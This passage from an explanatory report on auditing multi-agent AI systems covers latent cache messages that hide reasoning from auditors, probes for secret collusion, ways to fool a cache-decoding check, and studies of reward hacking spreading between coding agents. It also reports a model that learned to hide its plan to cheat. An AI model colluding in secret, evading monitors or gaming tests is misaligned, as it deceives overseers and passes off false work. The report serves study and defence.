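Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices.

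None of these articles mentions multi-agent systems, and Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or verified agent identities. Suppose a bank uses one agent to collect an applicant's income data, another to calculate a credit score and a third to write the decision. A log might record the application, the score and the time, but not which agent supplied a wrong income. Whether such a log is enough depends on what level of traceability is appropriate for a credit-decision system.

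If the three agents come from different companies, each company may control only its own part of the record. Article 25 generally requires the provider of the whole system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The bank's provider could use this agreement to require every supplier to pass on the run's identifier and sign its agent's entries.

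## Agents that exchange internal states instead of text

A log can meet every requirement of the AI Act and still be of little use if nobody can read the messages in it. Most agents write to each other in ordinary language, but since 2025 researchers have also built teams whose agents exchange internal states, which are numbers from inside the model. This saves time and tokens but gives an auditor no text to check.

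### The case for readable parts

The argument that a system of separate parts is easier to check than one large model predates today's agent teams. Ought (2022), a non-profit research lab, argued that developers should supervise how an AI system reaches a result instead of only rewarding good results. It used the term "process-based" for systems that split a task into steps people can understand and supervise directly. To decide whether iron supplements help, such a system might search for studies, check the design and risk of bias of each one, discard the weak ones and summarize the rest. A reader can check each step without already knowing the answer.

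Ought also warned that the role of a clearly named part may still be unclear. MuZero, which plays Go and chess, has a separate network for predicting what happens next. But its developers trained all its networks together to win, so that network need not represent the game in a way people can interpret.

An auditor can rely on the messages between agents only if they are complete, reflect the senders' reasons and are short enough to read. None of this is guaranteed, even though teams of agents that write to each other seem to fit the process-based description. The asset manager's agent C received a message without its table, and the travel chatbot left out the departure city. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example in which a coding agent's ambiguous instruction leads a writing agent to put text in the wrong place.

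An agent's messages can also hide its aims. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. Some agents had secret instructions to push for one option. In 57% of these attempts, no colluding agent argued for that option in public before the vote. The colluding agents were told to avoid notice, so ordinary agents probably leave out their aims less often.

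The volume of text is another obstacle. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a text-based team of four agents wrote about 38,600 tokens per question, or about 29,000 words at three-quarters of a word per token. A single agent wrote 12,900 tokens per question.

### How LatentMAS passes a message

Those token counts come from Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, who built LatentMAS to avoid writing most of this text. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence:

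1. The planner processes the question and its instructions. The model's last layer produces a list of numbers for the latest position in the text, called a hidden state.
2. A model would normally use the hidden state to choose a token. LatentMAS instead converts it into a new input and feeds it straight back into the model. It repeats this up to 80 times, and Zou and colleagues call the results "latent thoughts".
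3. The software copies the planner's KV cache, the keys and values stored at every layer. The cache covers the question, the instructions and the latent thoughts.
4. It puts this cache in front of the critic's own. The critic's attention layers can then draw on the planner's work as if the critic had already processed it.
5. The critic adds its own latent thoughts and the software passes the cache on. Only the solver writes text.

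The conversion in step 2 is necessary because a model's outputs and inputs may have different formats. If h is the hidden state, the new input is

e = h × Wₐ, with Wₐ ≈ W_out⁺ × W_in

where W_in and W_out are the tables that link tokens to the model's input and output vectors, and ⁺ marks an approximate inverse. The method requires no training, but in its basic form all the agents must run on models with the same internal layout.

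Zou and colleagues argue that latent thoughts can carry much more than text. Suppose a hidden state has d independent directions, each of which can be −1, 0 or 1. There are then 3ᵈ possible states, and telling them apart in text takes at least

d × log 3 / log V

tokens, where V is the size of the vocabulary. For Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, this comes to about 236 tokens per latent step. The result depends on the assumption about directions, and it describes how much a step could hold, not how much the next agent uses.

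### Reported gains and a conflicting replication

The table shows results for the four-agent sequence with Qwen3-8B. The tokens are those written as text, and the times are for whole runs.

| Benchmark | System | Accuracy | Tokens | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Single agent | 81.1% | 1,280 | 449 |
| | Text team | 92.3% | 2,324 | 1,739 |
| | LatentMAS | 93.8% | 860 | 543 |
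| MedQA (medical exams) | Single agent | 53.0% | 2,098 | 476 |
| | Text team | 75.0% | 4,260 | 1,923 |
| | LatentMAS | 75.3% | 1,555 | 928 |
| AIME 2024 | Single agent | 50.0% | 12,891 | 421 |
| | Text team | 53.3% | 38,596 | 2,808 |
| | LatentMAS | 56.7% | 8,953 | 688 |

Zou and colleagues report that, across nine benchmarks, the sequential version of LatentMAS was 14.6% more accurate than a single agent and 2.8% more accurate than a team that exchanged text. It wrote 70.8% fewer tokens than the text team and ran four times as fast. The published Qwen3 results show an average gain of about 7.7 percentage points over the single agent and 1.5 over the text team. A developer who used text messages would therefore have kept most of the accuracy gain, but not the savings in tokens and time. LatentMAS wrote less text than a single agent but was usually slower.

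*LatentLens* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results. It separates the effect of the latent thoughts from the effect of the extra instructions a team receives. In its "prompts only" condition, the final agent gets the cache of the earlier agents' instructions but none of their thoughts. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| System | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
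|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| Prompts only | 79.2% | 81.6% |
| Text team | 80.6% | 83.0% |
| LatentMAS, 20 latent steps | 72.9% | 64.2% |

So adding latent thoughts to the same instructions made both models worse. The largest drops were in coding, where many of LatentMAS's answers weren't valid code.

The conversion matrix seems to be part of the cause. Qwen3-4B uses the same table for inputs and outputs, so the matrix changes almost nothing. Qwen3-8B has separate tables, and Yang and colleagues found that the matrix reconstructs its input table very poorly. Removing the matrix restored most of the lost accuracy, whereas Zou and colleagues had found that using it helped. Qwen3-4B still did worse without the matrix than with prompts only.

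The two studies also report different scores for the single agent. With Qwen3-8B on MedQA, Zou and colleagues measured 53.0% and Yang and colleagues measured 75.3%, the same score that Zou and colleagues report for LatentMAS. Different prompts or ways of extracting answers might explain the gap. If the higher figure is right, the largest gain in the first table mostly reflects a weak baseline.

### What the receiver takes from the cache

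A team may do better with a cache even if the cache's content doesn't matter. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving LatentMAS's final agent the cache from a different question. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 93.7% with either the right or the wrong cache. On MedQA, the wrong cache lowered the score by only 0.4 points, while a cache filled with zeros lowered it by 14.7. The final agent needed a well-formed cache, but which question it came from hardly mattered.

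The result was the opposite when the sender had information the receiver lacked. The sender's input contained four invented names, each paired with an invented word, and the receiver had to identify the name paired with a given word. Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs when it received the right cache. With a cache about irrelevant pairs, it was right about 24% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing. With the cache from another question, about 64% of its answers matched that question's pairs.

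*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) found a more mixed pattern in smaller samples. On 60 hard mathematics problems, LatentMAS's messages raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points, and messages from other problems still raised it by 8.3 points.

These tests matter for auditing because subagents in systems such as Anthropic's Research read pages that the lead agent hasn't seen. If such agents exchanged caches, the content of a message could determine the answer. A receiver can also act on a wrong message without the text showing it.

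### Messages between different models

Cache-to-Cache lets one model pass its cache to a different model. Both models process the question, and a small trained network converts the first model's cache and adds it to the second's. A trained gate at each layer determines whether the second model uses the addition. Fu and colleagues report that average accuracy was 6.4% to 14.2% higher than the individual models achieved alone and 3.1% to 5.4% higher than with text messages. The method was also 2.5 times as fast as text messages. With two very small models, an answer took 0.45 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds when the first model wrote out its analysis.

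Cheng and colleagues could not detect any private facts passing through the released version. The right cache produced 114 to 117 correct answers out of 500, and a mismatched one produced 104 to 126. This doesn't disprove the benchmark gains. Both models processed the same text in training, so the network may never have had to transmit information that only one of them had. The training also fits Ought's warning, since it adjusts the network to improve the final answer without requiring the exchanged numbers to mean anything to a person.

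Newer methods compress latent messages (*LatCom*, 2026) or combine them with text (*HyLaT*, 2026). *HyLaT* plots the latent part of its messages and shows that those from the same benchmark cluster together. An auditor could perhaps use such a plot to tell that a message was about mathematics, but not to find a wrong number in it.

According to the survey *Beyond tokens* (2026), developers now tend to use text where people need to oversee the work, such as in final answers, and latent messages between agents. This would hide handovers like the one that lost the asset manager's table.

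### What remains in the trace

A tracing tool can still record that the planner sent its cache to the critic, when it did so and how large the cache was. But the trace doesn't show what the planner concluded, unless somebody can decode the cache.

In an example from Zou and colleagues, a puzzle describes 30 bees leaving a hive, 15 returning and 60 more leaving, and asks how many come back at the end if all of them do. The team that exchanged text answered 15. Its messages show that the critic wrongly excluded the 60 bees and that the later agents repeated the mistake. LatentMAS gave the correct answer, 75. Its solver wrote "According to the refiner's plan", but the refiner had written no plan, so an auditor would have had no plan to compare with the answer if it had been wrong.

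LatentMAS has a "debug mode" in which each agent produces its latent thoughts and also writes a text answer from the same instructions and cache. The next agent receives only the latent thoughts. In 100 GSM8K runs, the text was correct in 77 of the 80 runs with a correct final answer and contained an error in 18 of the 20 with a wrong one.

Zou and colleagues conclude that the text is a reliable guide to the latent thoughts. But the text isn't a translation of those thoughts, and a hard or confusing question could cause errors in both even if they had little else in common. A stronger test would be to change the latent thoughts and see whether the text changed to match.

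The text can also be misread. In one failed run, the doll in the question cost as much as three action figures, but the agents wrongly added the price of a toy car. The researchers blame the refiner, whose debug text contains this mistake. But in the critic's text, the doll's price already depends on the car, so the critic might be at fault under Who&When's definition, which is based on the earliest mistake.

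LatentMAS's intermediate agents make no random choices, so an auditor with the model, the settings and a log of the original inputs could recreate their caches after a failure, without running debug mode all the time. This would work only for models whose internal states the auditor can access.

### Reading facts out of a cache

Little research has tried to decode what agents exchange in this way. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model, the Calibrated Latent Reader, trained to answer fixed questions about a cache. In the test, one Qwen3-4B agent held private facts from an artificial log, sent a cache to another agent, and made a public statement. The researchers then replaced some caches with ones that differed in a single fact.

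To check a cache, the software turns the public statement into factual questions with expected answers. The reader estimates the probability of each expected answer from the cache, and the software averages the logarithms:

score = (1/k) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ)

With four questions and a probability of 0.9 for each, the score is about −0.11. If one probability falls to 0.01, the score drops to −1.23, so a single contradiction stands out. The software raises an alarm when the score is below a threshold set using honest messages.

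The reader identified individual facts with 99.5% accuracy. With 16 questions per message, the check caught 93.1% of the substituted caches when set to allow false alarms on 5% of honest ones, and 83.9% when set to allow them on 1%. If one message in 1,000 were false, even the 1% setting would produce about 12 false alarms for every false message it caught.

The method works best when the auditor knows what to ask. It could check whether a cache contains a stated earnings figure, but it could not summarize an unexpected plan. Wang and colleagues also trained the reader on 8,000 groups of artificial messages, and real caches are likely to be more varied.

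Deliberate evasion is a more serious problem, because the reader works from a compressed version of the cache and some changes are lost in the compression. An attacker who knew how the check worked could change the cache by 1% of its size, make the receiver give a false answer and pass the check about 70% of the time. A watermark such as *KVMARK* (2026) is meant to reveal tampering in transit, but doesn't show what the cache contains.

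Decoding also creates a privacy risk. *LCGuard* (2026) warns that someone with access to shared caches could train a decoder to reconstruct the agents' inputs, and proposes altering the caches to remove sensitive information. Those changes might also remove information that an auditor wants to read.

### Signs of collusion inside the agents

Other researchers look for secret coordination in the internal states of agents that communicate in text. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on committee discussions, scored each agent and combined the scores for the group. They then applied the probes to a blackjack game in which colluding players sent each other hidden signals about the cards.

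For all four open-weight models, the best way of combining the scores separated colluding groups from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and some examples from the committee discussions, detected collusion in 11 of the 20 games where it occurred.

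The probes' ability to detect collusion carried over only partly to environments where nobody had told the agents to collude. In one such environment, agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive runs, so reading their messages would rarely have revealed it.

Mohsin and Rahman found a likely reason. In the earlier tests, all of the colluding agents and none of the honest ones had been instructed to collude. When the researchers added agents that received the instruction but refused, the published type of probe could not tell them from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained with refusing agents as examples reached an AUROC of 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the agents' context.

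Collusion was harder to detect when the agents chose it themselves. When all agents had the same prompt and could choose whether to collude, a new probe distinguished those that colluded from those that did not with an AUROC of 0.73. Used as a monitor, it caught 45% of attempts with false alarms on 1% of honest runs, while the best monitor that reads every agent's public position would catch 5%. When the researchers trained the goal into the model's weights, the probes recognized these agents almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995).

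Probes therefore provide information that a transcript lacks, even when agents write to each other in plain language. But they require access to activations, which outside auditors of commercial models rarely have.

### The comparison with a single model's reasoning

One reply is that replacing messages with internal states loses little, because much of a single model's reasoning is hidden too. Wang and colleagues tested their reader on two single models that do all their intermediate reasoning in hidden states, much like a LatentMAS agent. Given four possible answers, it predicted the model's final answer 76% of the time for one and 72% for the other. With the hidden states blanked out, those rates fell to 36% and 39%.

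Most single agents write out their reasoning, so it is fairer to compare a team's messages with that text. It isn't fully reliable either. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that written explanations can omit factors that influenced the answer. They, like Rose and colleagues, also cite 2025 work on how a model penalized during training for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to leave out the plan and still cheat.

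Text is easier to test than latent messages, even when it misrepresents the sender's reasons. An investigator can change one sentence in an agent's reasoning or in a message between agents, rerun the next step and see whether the result changes. An investigator can also replace a whole cache, as Cheng and colleagues did, but can't yet simply correct one claim in it and leave the rest unchanged.

Outsiders often can't see an individual agent's reasoning. Anthropic's tracing tools, for example, leave out the model's extended thinking. The messages between agents may then be the only intermediate reasoning an auditor can read, and a team that switched from text to internal states would lose that readable record.

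## Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

When agents can read each other's work, they can copy it, including work that breaks the rules. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this copying. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on whether coding agents cheat more after seeing a teammate cheat.

The cheating in these experiments is reward hacking, which means earning credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. For example, a coding agent might write a program that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer.

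### A test that correct code fails

Vaid used programming problems from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark in which one of the visible tests expects a wrong answer. Suppose a program should add two numbers, but a test expects 2 + 3 to equal 6. Correct code fails this test, but an agent can pass it by adding a line that returns 6 when the inputs are 2 and 3. The agents had instructions not to do this, and to write "ABORT" and explain the problem if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

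In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code. In most versions, software labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it failed. Correct code always failed those tests, so it was always labelled "rejected".

Vaid registered the design and predictions before each experiment. The total of 20,111 agents counts an agent once for every round it worked. The experiments covered six commercial models, but 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the main results are mostly about that model.

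### What one accepted cheat changes

When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

The gap between 7% and 94% overstates the influence of teammates, because the team agents also read a sentence saying code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that sentence, while 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without reading it. Telling an agent how the grading worked was therefore enough to start the cheating without a team.

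A fairer comparison varies only the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single accepted cheat had a large effect on all three models. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the six. All 84 of its agents that saw an accepted cheat reported the faulty test.

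*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) ranked the companies' models differently. The researchers showed agents ten submissions from a model that had learned in training to add a file that makes failed tests look like passes. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in about 85% of its own submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it received the error report, it cheated in about 25% of cases. A test of first attempts alone would have missed this. The two studies used different model versions and different cheats, so neither shows that one company's models are generally safer in teams.

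### When cheating grows or fades

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a small amount of cheating grows as work passes along a chain of agents. Suppose each agent sees k passing submissions from the previous agent, and a small share x of those are cheats. The chance that the agent sees a cheat is then about k × x. Let θ be the probability that it cheats after seeing one, and u the probability that it passes the tests when it has seen none. The share of cheats among its own passing submissions is about

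x_next ≈ (k × θ / u) × x

Cheating grows if k × θ / u is greater than 1. If agents see five submissions (k = 5) and copy a cheat 10% of the time (θ = 0.1), the result is 0.63 on an easy task with u = 0.8, so cheating fades. On a hard task with u = 0.3, it is 1.67, so cheating grows, because hard tasks produce fewer honest successes to dilute the cheats.

Vaid's task is an extreme case because correct code never passes, so it can't dilute the cheats. The 94% figure probably overstates how much cheating would spread in an ordinary software project, where most accepted code is sound.

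### Rejected cheats and late warnings

Vaid expected agents to copy a cheat mainly because the "accepted" label seemed to permit it, and tested this by removing parts of the record. With the full record, 81 of 84 agents copied the cheat. Without the labels, 74 did, and without the sentence about acceptance, 68 did. In another experiment, a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

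Permission therefore matters, but most agents copied the cheat even after the reversal. Vaid's other explanation is that agents find a working method in the record, since the teammate's code passes the faulty test that every honest attempt fails.

Vaid also looked for a representation of permission in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, using a probe like ones other researchers have used to detect collusion. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed), agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw it without labels scored 0.35. The confidence intervals overlap, so this only weakly supports the permission explanation.

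Replacing the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code did not stop the copying either. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. That is far below 94%, so rejection seems to help. But the experiment had no comparison group that saw no cheats, so we can't tell how many of the 34% would have cheated anyway.

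Vaid suggests testing whether it helps to remove rejected cheats from the shared record. An auditor would still need them, so the developer would have to keep a second record that the agents can't read.

An honest agent's warning worked well if it came before the software accepted the cheat. When the cheat was unlabelled, a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In a later experiment, 20% of warned agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did when it was labelled as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that software accept code only after it passes hidden tests, which agents can't tailor their code to.

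Cheating can also affect a team without other agents copying it. Hu and colleagues found that several orchestrators gave more work to a cheating agent than to an honest version of the same model, because the cheater's code passed more often. Separate reviewing agents blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions.

### Influence and similarity in a network

To see how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem for several rounds and saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

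This contrast alone does not prove that agents copied their neighbours. In human networks, friends often behave alike because people choose friends who resemble them. These agents didn't choose their neighbours, but they could still behave alike for other reasons, such as working on the same problem. On one of the two problems, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Influence can also run in the opposite direction. If agent B copies agent A's cheating, A then has a cheating neighbour but didn't learn to cheat from it.

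Seeing honest work fail probably also started much of the cheating. On the problem where cheating spread, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and the share rose to 30% over the next three rounds. Each network had 191 agents that Vaid had not planted, and at most six of those (3%) were next to the planted cheater, so most of the agents that cheated in the first round couldn't have copied it. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when the record was empty.

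Random assignment can separate influence from similarity. If chance decides which agents see a cheat, an agent's tendencies, its problem and its neighbours don't affect whether it sees one. The agents that see a cheat and those that don't will be alike on average, so a large difference in their behaviour must come from what they saw.

Vaid's experiments with planted records have the same advantage. All the agents in a comparison began as copies of the same model, and Vaid decided which record each one saw, usually giving each version to 84 agents spread evenly over the same 14 problems. The rise from 44% to 96% for Luna in the table is therefore much better evidence of influence than the contrast between neighbours. Vaid also decided in which networks the honest agents posted warnings. After three rounds, 12% of agents in those networks cheated, compared with 30% where the honest agents stayed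 silent.

### A single agent and its own earlier cheat

Using a single agent may not avoid the problem, because the agent still reads its own earlier work. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 84 of 84 when the same code was presented as a teammate's. Most of the effect therefore doesn't require a second agent. However, the agents had not written the earlier code themselves, and an agent that had chosen to cheat might behave differently.

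Cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap nearly disappeared, at 39% against 32%. So the continuous history that makes a single agent easier to follow can also carry cheating from one task to the next, and handing over to a fresh agent can largely prevent this.

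Independent agents whose answers go to a majority vote can't copy each other, but they may share weaknesses. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. A vote among agents this similar might repeat a shared mistake.

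### Why testing each agent is not enough

A company that tested Luna agents alone, without the sentence about acceptance, would have seen 93% of them follow the rule and had no warning that nearly all would cheat in a team.

Groups of agents can also fail without cheating. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while the facts that favoured the better one were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models only 17% to 36%. Agents didn't mention facts that only they knew, or didn't insist on them once the others agreed with each other.

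Testing every possible group is impractical. Ten different agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more (2¹⁰ − 10 − 1). They also form 45 pairs, and if each pair may or may not exchange messages, there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible patterns of connection. At a thousand tests a second, testing them all would take more than 1,100 years. Many of these patterns are equivalent if the agents are identical, but not if the agents have different tools and instructions.

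Group size can also matter. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated agents that met in pairs and earned points for choosing the same word. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A test with five agents would have missed this reversal. Very large groups were easier to predict. Above a size that depended on the model and the words, every group that reached agreement chose the same word, and equations could predict which one. A developer may therefore not need to test every size, at least for simple interactions like these.

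Developers have published few tests of groups of agents, and according to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the safety reports released with new models up to August 2026 contained almost none. A practical minimum would be to test the exact team a company plans to use, with one agent set up to cheat or make a mistake.

It is unclear how often cheating would start and spread in such a team. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Anderson describes a real cyberattack in which an OpenAI agent justified continuing by noting that its peers were doing the same, but those agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

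### Changing one message in a debate

Vaid changed what agents saw before they started work. *Introspecter* (2026) describes an open-source platform that lets researchers change something partway through a debate between agents. The agents then redo the rest of the debate, much as in the reruns Chen and colleagues used to test a diagnosis. Suppose agent B gives up a correct answer after reading a mistaken argument from agent A. A researcher could replace A's message with a correct argument, then check whether B keeps the correct answer and whether the group reaches it.

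The group might also succeed on a rerun by chance. In one setup that *MASIF* (2026) tested, 42.1% of failed runs succeeded when rerun without any correction, and correcting a suspected error brought no clear further benefit. In four of the study's seven setups, however, corrections made substantially more failed runs succeed than plain reruns did.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore compares each change with a replay of the original step:

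effect = share of successes with the change − share of successes without it

The method continues the run five times with the changed step and five times with the original. If four of the changed runs and two of the original runs succeed, the estimated effect is 40 percentage points. With only five runs of each kind, one lucky result would shift the estimate by 20 points.

Even a large effect doesn't prove that the failure had a single cause. *DoVer* reports that several changes can each fix the same failed run. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) adds that a complete rerun may succeed by taking a different path, without correcting the original fault. In the debate, either changing A's message or telling B to be more sceptical might work. An auditor could then conclude that either change would have helped, but not that A alone was responsible.

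### Measuring coordination across a group

An investigator who doesn't know which message to change could first check whether the agents are coordinating at all. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) presents a statistical test for this that uses only a record of the agents' actions.

Riedl had groups of ten agents play a guessing game. Each agent picked a number from 0 to 50, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate or see each other's guesses. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten responded the same way, the total would swing back and forth past the target, so they needed to respond differently from one another.

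The test looks for information that exists only in the combination of agents. Suppose two agents each pick 0 or 1 at random, and the group wins if they differ. Knowing one agent's choice reveals nothing about the result, but knowing both reveals it completely. Riedl measures this with mutual information, written I, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. One version of the test calculates

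score = I(V; V_next) − [I(X₁; V_next) + … + I(Xₙ; V_next)]

where V is the group's error in one round, V_next is its error in the next round, and X₁ to Xₙ are the agents' individual guesses. A positive score means that the group's error predicts the next error better than the separate predictions from each agent's guess combined.

Chance can also produce a positive score, so Riedl compares the real score with scores from shuffled data. Shuffling the order of the rounds disrupts how agents respond to each other over time. Shuffling guesses among the agents within each round removes any stable roles.

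Riedl tested 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first gave only the game's instructions and a suggested strategy. The second gave each agent a personality, and the third also told agents to consider what the others might guess. When results were pooled across groups, the test detected coordination with all three prompts. But the guesses of three agents, taken together, helped predict the group's next error only with the third prompt. The groups won about equally often with each prompt, so more coordination did not clearly improve results.

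The pooled result is weak evidence about any one group. With the formula above, only about 3.5% of groups passed the usual 5% threshold for significance, fewer than expected by chance. A version of the test for pairs of agents found significant coordination in about 32% of groups. When Riedl divided the guesses more finely and compared the groups with simple programs that cannot coordinate, only the groups whose agents were told to think about the others still passed. An auditor with one suspicious run would therefore have trouble drawing a conclusion from this test.

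The test might also miss the kind of spread that Vaid studied. If agent B copies agent A's cheat, A's behaviour alone predicts B's, and the combination adds nothing. An investigator could better detect copying by recording what each agent saw before it cheated and comparing that agent with others that saw something else.
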